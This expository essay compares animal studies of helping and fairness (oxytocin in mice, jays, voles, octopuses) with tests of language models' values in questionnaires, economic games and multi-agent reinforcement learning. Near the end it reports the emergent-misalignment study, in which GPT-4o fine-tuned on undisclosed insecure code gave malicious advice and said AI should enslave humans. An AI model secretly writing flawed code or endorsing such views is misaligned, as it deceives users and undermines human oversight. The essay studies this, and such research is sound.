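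Oxytocin has a comparable role in mice. *Oxytocin enhances observational fear in mice* reports that oxytocin strengthened the fear mice developed from watching other mice, and that a drug that blocks its receptor prevented it. Neither treatment changed how mice learned to fear something that had hurt them directly, so oxytocin was not just changing how fearful they were in general.

A fish that catches fear from its neighbours does not necessarily care about them, since it may freeze when they do to avoid a predator. Oxytocin also does not make all zebrafish more sociable. *Social isolation modulates appetite and avoidance behavior via a common oxytocinergic circuit* cites evidence that zebrafish without working oxytocin receptors developed stronger social behaviour, and suggests that oxytocin's role may have changed during evolution or may change as a fish grows up.

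An experiment with pinyon jays, members of the crow family, comes closer to the giving tests. Juan Duque and colleagues (2018) let jays choose whether food went to a partner or to an empty cage. When the jays got food themselves either way, they favoured the partner, and a high dose of mesotocin strengthened this preference. They did not favour the partner when they got nothing. So a version of the same chemical affects giving in a bird whose pallium is organised very differently from ours, though only when the giver loses nothing and also gets food.

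### Mice that tend unconscious companions

In 2025 four teams reported that mice tend a companion that has lost consciousness. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice*, put an anaesthetised mouse in a chamber with an untrained one, which soon began to lick its eyes and mouth and groom its body. Mice that received this attention got back on their feet sooner than mice that did not (15 in each group). The helpers showed much less interest in a dead mouse or a stuffed toy.

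Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, saw mice respond more forcefully, gripping an unconscious cagemate's tongue with their teeth and pulling it repeatedly. Ten anaesthetised mice with a companion present woke sooner than nine left alone. The researchers then pinched anaesthetised mice on the tongue, hind paw or back, and only the tongue pinch significantly shortened the time to waking. They traced this effect to a nerve pathway from the tongue to a part of the brainstem that promotes wakefulness.

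Wenjian Sun's team at the University of Southern California noticed the same tongue-pulling during an unrelated experiment. Their mice did it more for familiar partners, and rarely for partners that were active or asleep. When the researchers put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the helper removed it in 80% of cases, but helpers ignored objects in the rectum or genitals, according to ScienceAlert. The fourth study, *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, by Sun, Wu and Hong, found that activity in the medial amygdala reflects whether another mouse is unresponsive, and that this region drives grooming of the unresponsive mouse's head.

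Oxytocin seems to help cause this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary mice with mice that lacked the oxytocin gene, with nine males and eleven females of each type. Those without the gene took longer to approach an unconscious mouse and spent less time licking it. Temporarily suppressing oxytocin neurons in ordinary mice had the same effect, so abnormal development can't be the whole explanation.

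The researchers then separated two routes that oxytocin takes from the hypothalamus. One leads to the central amygdala, where a brief burst of activity helps start the licking. The other leads to a neighbouring region and stays active while the licking continues. Mice avoided the place where the researchers had switched on the first route with light, so the signal that starts the licking is apparently unpleasant.

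Other results from the same study suggest that helpers act partly because the sight of an unconscious mouse upsets them. Mice behind a divider had more stress hormone in their blood when the mouse on the other side was unconscious than when it was awake. A drug that blocks part of the stress response made mice slower to approach and reduced their licking. Licking also lowered the helper's own stress.

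A mouse might therefore lick its companion to make itself feel better. That doesn't settle whether it cares, because people who can't bear to see someone suffer also feel better after helping. Batson and other psychologists have separated concern for others from the desire for relief in humans by giving people an easy way to leave, since someone who only wants relief can walk away. In one test, 11 mice could spend time near either an unconscious mouse or an awake one. They spent more time near the unconscious one, which we wouldn't expect if they only wanted to escape an upsetting sight, though they may have been curious.

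Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, studied mice that groom cagemates in pain and lick their injuries. They found a brain pathway that uses vasopressin and leads to the reward system, where it reinforces the grooming. So even within one species, outwardly similar acts of care can depend on both unpleasant and rewarding signals.

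### Are the mice trying to help?

Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, thinks "rescue" is too strong a word. In the USC experiments, the unconscious and dead mice lay on their backs, while the "sleeping" mice, which were probably also under anaesthetic, lay on their bellies. Mice rarely lie on their backs, and an exposed, open mouth may prompt another mouse to groom it and clear out any debris. The faster recovery may be a side effect. Arakawa also argues that if tongue-pulling shows a wish to save lives, then killing and eating each other's young, which mice also do, should count as a wish to murder.

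Arakawa's explanation fits the USC finding that mice treated dead partners much as they treated unconscious ones. But in Zhang's and Cao's experiments, mice mostly left dead mice alone. Posture can't explain that difference unless those teams laid out the dead mice differently. Perhaps the dead mice smelled different or were colder, but then the helpers were still responding to more than an open mouth. Researchers could test Arakawa's explanation by laying unconscious mice on their bellies and awake but restrained mice on their backs.

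Oxytocin does not always increase helping either. In *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest*, mice could gnaw through a paper lid to free a cagemate trapped in a tube. Oxytocin injections did not change how quickly they did this over ten days. The researchers injected the oxytocin into the abdomen, so little of it may have reached the brain. The mice may also have been interested in the tube and its lid, as the title suggests.

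The results of one rat experiment are harder to explain by curiosity. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) describes the experiment, from 2020, in which rats could press either of two levers for food, one of which also gave a neighbour an electric shock. The rats switched away from the harmful lever, but they were less willing to spare their neighbour when that lever gave three pellets and the harmless one gave only one. They may have disliked the noise of a shocked neighbour rather than its suffering, but they would give up some food to avoid shocking it.

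Upbringing also affects helping behavior. *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior* (2026) compares mice that grew up in groups with mice that lived alone from weaning. As adults, the group-raised mice groomed a stressed partner more than a calm one. The isolated mice sniffed the stressed partner as much as the group-raised mice did, but did not groom it more than a calm one. Both groups inherited the same kind of brain, so the difference came from experience.

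### Octopuses on MDMA

Octopuses are the most distant animals in which anyone has tried this sort of experiment. About two thirds of an octopus's neurons lie outside its central nervous system, many of them in the arms, according to the *NSF Workshop Report*. Octopuses are also solitary and don't raise their young. A mother guards her eggs but usually dies around the time they hatch.

In 2018 Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave octopuses MDMA (ecstasy), a drug that makes many people feel warmer towards others. MDMA acts mainly by binding to a protein and releasing serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. The researchers first checked the octopus genome and found that the octopus version of this protein closely matches the human one where the drug attaches.

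The researchers then put octopuses in a tank with three connected chambers. One side chamber held a caged octopus, the other held an object, and the middle was empty. Without MDMA, the octopuses tended to avoid a caged male. After a bath in water containing the drug, four octopuses spent more time in his chamber and touched his cage more.

A test of four octopuses is weak evidence. If MDMA did nothing, all four would still change in the same direction one time in eight. Approaching a cage also doesn't show concern for the animal inside, because MDMA may have made the octopuses less fearful or made touching things more pleasant. The genetic comparison is more solid, but it only shows that the drug can act on the same protein in octopuses and humans.

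Researchers have since learned more about octopuses' nervous systems and natural behaviour than about whether this result holds. They can now record from the brain of a freely moving octopus. In 2024 Eduardo Sampaio and colleagues described octopuses hunting in groups with several species of reef fish and striking some of the fish with their arms. Octopuses are evidently more responsive to company than their solitary habits suggest. But hunting together gets the octopus a meal, so it isn't evidence that an octopus values another animal's welfare.

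### Learning machinery and reward signals

The experiments on vertebrates suggest that a brain's learning machinery and its innate reward signals can evolve separately. Jays and mice learn with differently organised palliums, yet versions of oxytocin affect how both treat companions. Prairie and meadow voles have nearly the same learning machinery but want different things from a partner. Even within one species, Zhang and Cao both found a difference between the sexes, with female mice doing less for unconscious strangers than for cagemates and males treating the two alike.

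This is roughly what one would expect from Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers it. That division also gives a more specific prediction than either descent or overall architecture does. If innate signals explain which species give, azure-winged magpies should differ from ravens in the chemistry of the brain's social network, perhaps in where they have receptors, and should resemble marmosets in what that chemistry does. To test this, researchers would have to map receptors in the species that took the giving test, then see whether the maps predict the scores. No one has yet done this, so the evidence for the idea comes mainly from voles and mice.

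Shared chemistry is also weak evidence of shared motives. Oxytocin affects fear and grooming, but it also makes the womb contract during labour and releases milk, so we can't infer much about what an animal wants from finding oxytocin in it. A motive also doesn't have to depend on one chemical. Years of drug experiments suggested that prairie voles need oxytocin receptors to form pairs. But in 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues bred prairie voles without working receptors, and the voles still formed pairs and cared for their young. Other chemicals may have taken over during development. If so, two species could share a drive without sharing the chemistry behind it.

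### Which level counts as architecture?

A deeper problem with asking whether architecture predicts values is that the similarity of two brains' architectures depends on which features one examines and how closely.

| Level of description | Birds compared with mammals |
|---|---|
| Layout of the pallium | Different: mostly clusters in birds, layers in mammals |
| Where and in what order its neurons form | Different |
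| Excitatory neurons | Mostly different |
| Inhibitory neurons | Mostly similar |
| Three-step sensory circuit | Similar |
| Activity while remembering something | Similar in crows and primates |
| Social decision-making network | Similar regions and receptors |

A writer could cite the first three rows to argue that magpies are generous despite having brains very unlike ours, or the other four to argue that they are generous because their brains are like ours. Researchers also disagree within a single level. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) describes the cell types of the vertebrate forebrain as deeply conserved, whereas Rueda-Alaña and colleagues stress how far the excitatory ones have diverged.

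Defenders of the distance hypothesis can test its architectural half only if they choose a level of architecture in advance and explain why it should affect values. The layout of the pallium seems a poor choice, since species with the same layout differ so much in giving. Receptors in the reward system seem a better one, at least for voles. But those receptors help determine what an animal finds rewarding, so they belong with its innate reward signals at least as much as with its architecture. An AI developer who wanted to copy what made the meadow voles loyal would have to change what the system is rewarded for, but could keep the same network design.

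## What language models say and choose in tests made for humans

Language models lack the social chemistry that birds and mammals share, and their design has little in common with a brain's. If values depended closely on either, models should answer tests of human values very differently from people, though training on human writing could still make their answers humanlike. In 2025 and 2026, researchers gave models many of the tests that psychologists and economists use on people, so the two sets of answers can be compared directly.

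### Ten values on a circle

The most widely used questionnaire is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which divides human values into ten types: power, achievement, hedonism (pleasure), stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for those close to you), tradition, conformity and security. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. People who value tradition tend to value conformity too, while those who value power tend to value universalism less. Each item in the 40-item version of the questionnaire describes a fictional person, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much that person resembles them.

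Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, used it to test whether models can reproduce the way human values fit together. They told seven models to imagine being someone who greatly values one of the ten, such as power, and repeated each question 100 times. From the answers they worked out how strongly each pair of values went together, and drew a map on which values that go together lie close to each other. They then moved, rotated and resized the model's map until it fitted the human one as well as possible. The score is

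similarity = 1 − *d*

where *d* is the remaining mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best results came from mixing the ten kinds of answer in the proportions in which people hold each value as their main one, and using the model without any assigned value to stand for people who have no main value. With that mixture, scores ranged from 0.77 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.88 for Llama-3-70B, and averaged 0.83. Larger models did not consistently do better.

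The researchers assigned the values, so these scores are not evidence of what a model itself values. A good novelist could answer as a power-hungry person would. The map also leaves out how much anyone cares about each value, so a society that put power first and one that put benevolence first could have identical maps. Yehudai and colleagues then checked whether the assigned values were associated with the same behaviour in models as in people. The models' patterns correlated with human ones at 0.78 on average in a game that pits self-interest against charity, but at only 0.39 on a questionnaire about helping and sharing.

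### Values without an assigned role

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave the same questionnaire to 47 Americans and ten models, which answered for themselves. Five of the models came from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The researchers also took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and asked respondents to choose among four actions, each written to express a different value. On the questionnaire, the models favoured self-direction, universalism and benevolence over power, achievement and tradition. The models' average profile correlated with the human average at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the Reddit requests.

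A correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence of similar values than it seems. Two language models wrote the options, and those expressing power may be worse advice in most situations than those expressing benevolence. Anyone who preferred sensible advice would then have much the same profile. Correlation also doesn't reflect the overall size of the scores, which were generally higher for the models than for people.

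In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the differences between models' and people's values. They asked each of 106 models 150,000 questions and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, after converting both to Schwartz's ten values. Their measure of distance increases when two groups differ in their average answers or in how much their members vary. The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484. Most models were further than that from every country, and about 92% of the squared distance came from differences in average answers. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less from one answer to the next than people within any country varied from one another.

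The two studies are compatible if models rank values in roughly the human order but express them more strongly and more uniformly than people do. This is hard to confirm because one study compared models with 47 Americans and the other with people around the world.

Models also don't match human answers closely on a broader set of tests. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning, including moral judgement. They measured the fit by *R*², the share of the variation in average human answers that a model's answers account for. The best model reached 0.59 on text-only experiments, compared with 0.93 when the answers of one half of the human participants were used to predict those of the other half. Newer and larger models did better, but improved much more slowly on these experiments than on mathematics and coding tests.

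### Giving, offering and refusing

Economic games are closer to the animal experiments, because the player decides who gets what. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and can give any amount of it to a stranger, who has no say. The game resembles the tests in which an ape can give food to a neighbour, except that giving reduces the giver's own share. People give away about 28% on average.

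Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46.4%. Telling the model that it was generous raised this share only to 49.1%, while telling it that it was selfish lowered the share to 22.1%. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 small models that anyone can download and run. None gave an average amount within five percentage points of the human average.

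A model that gives more than people do isn't necessarily more generous. The model gives away imaginary money that it couldn't spend anyway, whereas people in these experiments usually give up real money. A model that gives half may also just be following the familiar rule of sharing equally. Even when the typical amounts match, models' gifts can be spread differently from people's. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could transfer up to 30 cents to another person, depending on what they thought of that person's judgement. Human participants used the whole range, but Claude and GPT-4o transferred either nothing or 15 cents.

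In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, in which case neither gets anything, as in the children's game with sweets. People offer about 40% of the money on average and refuse about 16% of offers. The 12 models Bin Tareaf tested offered between 20% and 60% on average, and only one model's average was within five percentage points of the human one. Affonso (2026) studied larger models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* and found that Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%.

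Models differ even more in which offers they refuse. Bin Tareaf made each model fixed offers of 10 to 50 points out of 100. Qwen3-8B accepted all of them. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 refused nearly all of them, including equal splits, although refusing earned them nothing. People's sense of fairness usually leads them to refuse offers below about a third, and neither pattern looks like that.

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite result for a Gemma model, which accepted any positive offer. The study fitted Fehr and Schmidt's model and estimated *α*, the dislike of being behind, at 0.454 and *β*, the dislike of being ahead, at 0.542. Gemma therefore apparently minded being ahead more, while people usually show the reverse. But the estimate of *α* doesn't fit Gemma's choices. Someone offered *x* points out of 100 would be behind by 100 − 2*x*, and so should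 accept only if

*x* − *α*(100 − 2*x*) ≥ 0

An *α* of 0.454 implies refusing any offer below about 24 points. Gemma accepted such offers, so either its true *α* is lower or the formula doesn't describe how it chooses. The two Gemma models may have been different versions, but a change from refusing nearly everything to accepting everything suggests the set-up matters a great deal.

Some models are much more likely than people to pay to punish an unfair division. *Outraged AI* (2025) reports that the odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for OpenAI's o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rose sharply when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then changed little as the gap grew. This looks more like enforcing a rule than like resentment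 that grows with the injustice.

None of these games quite matches the animal experiments on unequal rewards, in which the partner loses nothing when an animal refuses. A close match would require something the model wants and can refuse, and it isn't clear what that would be.

### Cooperation

Two players in a prisoner's dilemma each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player therefore earns more by defecting whatever the other does, even though both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

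Affonso gave 25 models from seven developers this game and 37 others. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% among people who play the prisoner's dilemma once. When models played ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in the first nine rounds but never in the tenth.

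The range from 1.5% to 71.5% is not a fair comparison, however, because GPT-5 Nano played mainly against other models, while Claude Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, and only once in each condition. Claude cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5% of the time after its opponent defected, so its overall rate depended heavily on its opponents.

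| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Share given away in the dictator game | About 28% | 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B |
| Share offered in the ultimatum game | About 40% | 20% to 60% for 12 small models; 40% to 50% for Anthropic's |
| Ultimatum offers refused | About 16% | From none to nearly all |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games | About 37%, in a single round | 1.5% to 71.5%, mostly over ten rounds |
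| Cooperation in the last of ten rounds | 10% to 20% | 0% for Gemini 3 Pro; 57% for Claude Opus 4.6 |

The human averages lie within the range of the models' results for offers, refusals and cooperation, but no single model represents them all. We can't say that models in general are more or less kind than people, because that depends on the model and the game.

### Do models resemble each other more than people?

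In Huang and colleagues' dilemmas, the value profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00, whether the models were American or Chinese. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

Part of that contrast arises because most models answered 75,000 questions each, while each person answered about 107. With 107 answers, the share of choices that express a given value is typically off by about three percentage points, and such errors would spread out the human correlations even if everyone had the same values. They probably don't account for correlations as low as −0.79, but the real gap between models and people is smaller than the measured one.

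Other research finds that models are unusually alike even on questions that have little to do with values. Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree." Oak made up 95% of the models' answers, compared with 31% of people's first answers in an earlier survey. The most common answer was more dominant among models than among people in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare. But the request to name a virtue was among the prompts on which models agreed least, and the most common answer, honesty, accounted for only 23%. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that models agreed with each other several times more than with human readers about which sentences in a text matter.

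Models even share favourite animals. The blog post *AI loves octopuses* describes asking 22 models from five companies to name their favourite animal, 113 times each. The models chose octopuses 37% of the time, dolphins 24% and dogs 12%. The post suggests that training a model to be friendly and obedient also makes it prefer friendly, obedient animals, which might explain why dogs did much better than cats on most versions of the question. But a commenter found that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, chose cats in 17 of 20 attempts, although other versions and prompts gave different answers.

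Shared training data probably explains much of the resemblance. Parikh examined models whose developers had published versions from several stages of training. Before being trained as assistants, these models already ranked the most popular answer first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Training on example answers then made them give it much more often. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the favourite rose from 23% to 54%. Word frequency alone doesn't explain the models' choices. If they had chosen in proportion to how often each word appears in writing, the favourite would have averaged 12% of answers rather than 63%.

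Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tried to change which metaphors a model converged on. When they added one comparison of time to a sandwich to the model's example answers, it still preferred to compare time to a river. It adopted an odd metaphor only when they repeated the example about five to seven times. But a single example of a metaphor the model already favoured made that metaphor much more common. This suggests that later training mostly strengthens preferences a model has already picked up from text.

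Besides shared data, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) names similar architectures, similar training objectives and overlapping methods of later training as possible causes. Because most current models have all of these in common, comparing them can't show how much each one matters.

Cooperation is an important exception to the resemblance. Affonso found that the developer predicted cooperation better than a model's size or reasoning ability did, and that a developer's models could become more or less cooperative from one generation to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. These comparisons are fairer than the one between GPT-5 Nano and Claude, because the models in each series faced similar opponents. The most likely cause is the training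 that follows pretraining, which differs more between developers than the pretraining text does, though the companies don't publish enough detail to confirm this. If that is the cause, models can agree almost perfectly about which values matter and still treat a partner very differently.

### Tests that models have read about

Human participants have usually not read the research on these experiments, but language models have been trained on it. A model may therefore reproduce a famous result without having a preference that would lead to it, much as an animal may repeat a movement it learned in training. In both cases, researchers can address the problem by changing the task so that habit and preference lead to different choices.

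In one version of the ultimatum game, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that refusing any offer gave the model 40 points. The model should therefore have refused anything less. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though refusing would have given it more. Its cutoff was close to the one people use in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted even 10 points. Of the 12 models, only R1-Distill, the one its developers had trained to reason, reliably refused offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more.

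In a modified prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always earned more than defecting. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the final rounds. Defecting at the end is a well-known strategy in the ordinary game, but here it only lowered the model's score. Asking models whether they recognised a game did not help predict how they behaved.

Models' choices can also depend on how a test is presented. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, and telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Most changes in presentation had little effect, however. When the information stayed the same, 8 of 71 comparisons differed significantly, compared with 56 of 111 when the information changed. People also respond to changes in information, so not all of this sensitivity counts against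 models.

Rewording a prompt seems to change answers to questionnaires more than concrete choices. When Huang and colleagues reworded their prompts, scores typically varied by 9.3% on the values questionnaire but 2.5% on the dilemmas. Answers about favourite animals changed more. Dogs made up 12% of the answers when the question was about a favourite animal, 78% for the best animal, and 94% for the most likeable.

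An assigned role can change a model's choices more than most people's values change between situations. Bin Tareaf found that Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B, which otherwise cooperated in every round, never cooperated when given a self-interested role. The models may still have values of their own, since an actor can also play a selfish character. But we can usually see how people behave when they aren't acting. Developers train a model to behave as a helpful assistant, so the choices it makes without an assigned role may also come from playing a role.

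Weak evidence suggests that playing a role doesn't completely replace a model's usual preferences. Huang and colleagues found that models were good at picking the action that expressed a given value, but did slightly worse when told to play someone who held it. The largest drop was 6.6 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This could be resistance to the role, or the instruction to play a role may be harder to follow.

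### Words and conduct

Researchers judge animals entirely by what they do, so a fair comparison should give more weight to what models do than to what they say. The two often differ. Huang and colleagues found that the values models reported on the questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with those they expressed in the dilemmas. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41, so this gap does not by itself make models unlike us. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that researchers have increasingly turned from survey questions to choices in detailed scenarios because of such gaps. Choosing an action from a list is still closer to giving advice than to acting.

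Some studies have therefore looked at agents, models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) gave agents values to follow while they used websites. The values generally affected what the agents did, but sometimes an agent invoked its value and then acted on something else. For example, an agent assigned universalism clicked on discounts.

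What a model says and what it does can also differ when no moral question is involved. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) placed a model in a small grid where the researchers knew the best move from every position. In three of the failures it describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to go that way. The researchers also inferred from the model's internal activity which positions it preferred. After the model had reasoned, these preferences correctly predicted 45.2% of its moves in new cases. So an agent that acts against a value it has stated may not hold that value, or may hold it and fail to act on it. Researchers face the same difficulty with a chimpanzee that doesn't help its neighbour.

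## Experiments that change training or architecture separately

Animal species usually differ in several ways at once, and so do finished language models, since companies rarely change only one thing between them. But researchers can train their own artificial agents, changing one factor and keeping the rest the same. They have often varied rewards, training data and social setting in this way, and very rarely architecture.

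### Changing the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent starts by acting more or less at random, and a learning rule makes actions that led to reward more likely. The agent needs no human examples, so whatever it does for others must come from its rewards, its surroundings or its design.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a game called Cleanup, in which five agents share an apple field and a river. An agent earns 1 point for eating an apple and nothing for cleaning the river. It can also fine another agent, in which case it loses 1 point and the other loses 50. As waste builds up in the river, apples grow more slowly and eventually stop growing. Some agents therefore have to clean, but each does better by staying among the apples while others clean. Agents that learned only from their own points did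 not solve this problem.

The researchers then kept the network and the learning rule but changed the reward. They adapted Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, so that at each step agent *i* received

*uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − (*α*/(*N* − 1)) Σ max(*eⱼ* − *eᵢ*, 0) − (*β*/(*N* − 1)) Σ max(*eᵢ* − *eⱼ*, 0)

Here *rᵢ* is the points the agent earned at that step, *N* is the number of agents, and each *e* is a running total in which older points count for less. The sums run over the other agents. The *α* term penalises an agent for being behind, and the *β* term penalises it for being ahead. The strongest results came with *α* at 5 and *β* at 0.05. At that *β*, an agent whose running total is 10 points above every other agent's loses half a point at every step.

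In groups of five agents that disliked being ahead, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group ate well. Dislike of being behind did not help in Cleanup, but it did in a second game, where agents had to leave some apples uneaten so that more would grow. A single such agent could restrain the others by fining them, although the group lost a great deal to fines.

Hughes and colleagues also built three games that resemble the animal giving tests. Two agents were in separate rooms, and one could press a button. In "Give apples", the button added apples to the poorer agent's room without taking any from the agent that pressed it. Ordinary agents never pressed it, while agents that disliked being ahead often did. Those agents also pressed it in "Dictate apples", where the apples came from their own supply. In "Take apples", the button destroyed the richer agent's remaining apples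 without giving the other agent any, and agents that disliked being behind pressed it.

The same network can learn to be selfish, generous or spiteful depending on one term in its reward. The meadow voles with extra vasopressin receptors are the nearest animal parallel. But the programmers built in these agents' dislike of inequality, so the agents did not acquire it from experience. The result supports Byrnes's view that innate social drives can produce social behaviour, but doesn't test whether such behaviour can arise without them.

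### Judging others by one's own rewards

Hughes's agents also received information from the game about how well everyone else was doing, an advantage no animal has. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed that information in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its own experience, then applied the same predictor to what it saw happening to others. This is close to the shortcut behind Soares's argument about empathy, in which people use the machinery that models themselves to understand someone else.

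The simplest game is Escape Room. At each step, each of five agents stays put, pulls a lever or stands at a door. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point. If at least three agents pull at once, the door opens and each agent standing there earns 10. The best possible result is three agents pulling and two at the door, for a total of 2 × 10 − 3 = 17.

Pulling only ever benefits somebody else, and agents with purely selfish rewards never learned to do it. Suppose an agent also counts the average gain of the other four, with a weight of *α*. If it pulls together with two others, the other four gain (10 + 10 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4.5 on average. Pulling is then better than leaving the door shut if

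−1 + 4.5*α* > 0

so a weight above about 0.22 is enough. The best agents that judged others by their own rewards reached the full 17 points, as did agents that knew the others' true rewards.

This gives Soares's argument only limited support. The shared machinery let agents work out how others were doing, but the programmers still had to add a social term to make the agents care. Agents that received the others' rewards as plain numbers also cooperated, so once such a term exists, cooperation does not require modelling others in the same format as oneself. The experiment did not include the harder case of an agent that models itself and others separately and has no social term.

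The choice of social term also affected who did the work. In a version of Cleanup, agents that were rewarded for each other's true gains collected 1,530 apples in total, but the poorest agent got nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents that were penalized for inequality, and judged others by their own rewards, collected about 12% fewer apples, but each ate about a fifth of them and did about a fifth of the cleaning.

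Even a built-in dislike of inequality did not guarantee that sharing. When Mohamed and colleagues let each agent see only part of the map, cooperation among the inequality-averse agents collapsed. These agents estimated each other's future earnings, and with a partial view they reacted to gaps in earnings that didn't exist. Someone judging only by their behaviour might conclude that they had stopped caring about fairness, although their reward still penalised inequality.

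### Cooperation from selfish rewards

Agents can also learn to cooperate without any social term in their reward. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 1 point per round if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. Every agent tried only to maximise its own total.

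Agents trained only against another learning agent ended up defecting. The researchers then had them play half their games against another learner and half against simple players with randomly chosen strategies, without telling them which was which. The learners came to cooperate with each other. When the researchers revealed who the opponent was at the start of each game, the learners went back to defecting.

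Weis and colleagues traced the cooperation to agents' attempts to exploit each other. An agent that faces varied opponents has to work out during a game which kind it is facing, and adapt. An agent that adapts can be exploited, because an opponent can reward it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking more than a fair share. When the researchers paired two agents that had learned to exploit others in this way, each pushed the other towards cooperation. With one of the two learning methods the researchers tried, such pairs sometimes fell back into defection.

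The network and the payoffs were the same throughout, so changing an agent's training partners was enough to turn defection into cooperation. But the agents gained by cooperating. When they cooperated with each other, each earned 1 point a round instead of nothing, and they defected heavily against simple players that didn't reciprocate. The result therefore fits the behavioural ecologists' account better, and it doesn't count against Byrnes's theory as unrewarded help would.

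### Changing the training data

Researchers can also keep a language model's architecture fixed and train it on new examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. In about 20% of its answers to selected questions unrelated to code, the new model gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

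When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, the training had no such broad effect, so the code alone can't explain the change. The model apparently learned something about what sort of assistant would secretly write bad code. A narrow change in data affected its conduct in many other situations, as a change in values would. However, about 80% of the answers were still acceptable, so the model had not become consistently malicious.

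Training can also push a model's answers towards compassion. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on a few thousand artificial documents about animal welfare. The documents resembled institutional reports and contained no instructions to care about animals. They described concern for welfare as a practice of competent institutions that leads to better results, and associated it with helpful AI assistants. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on questions about animals paired with compassionate answers.

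They then gave both models a test called ANIMA. Its 26 questions cover topics such as farming, wildlife management and fictional species. Another language model marks each answer as pass or fail on up to 13 criteria, including whether it gives more weight to severe harm than to minor harm and whether it avoids favouring some species for their looks. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%.

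This doesn't establish that documents instil values better than conversations do. The first model learned from 5.12 million words and word fragments about compassion, about 27 times as many as the second model's 0.19 million. The test also partly measures skill at answering questions, since ordinary training on unrelated instructions raised a base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. Repeated runs gave a standard error of only about 0.3 percentage points, but they reused the same 26 questions, and a different set might have produced quite different scores.

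A better-controlled comparison used documents about urban density, another politically charged subject. The model trained on animal documents scored 55.7% on ANIMA, compared with 44.8% for the urban density model. It also showed more compassion towards humans on a separate 15-question test. The researchers had kept humans out of the animal documents, so the effect of the training seems to have extended beyond animals. But which model wrote the documents mattered almost as much as their topic. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh had three models write them from identical templates, the resulting ANIMA scores ranged from 37.3% to 46.7%.

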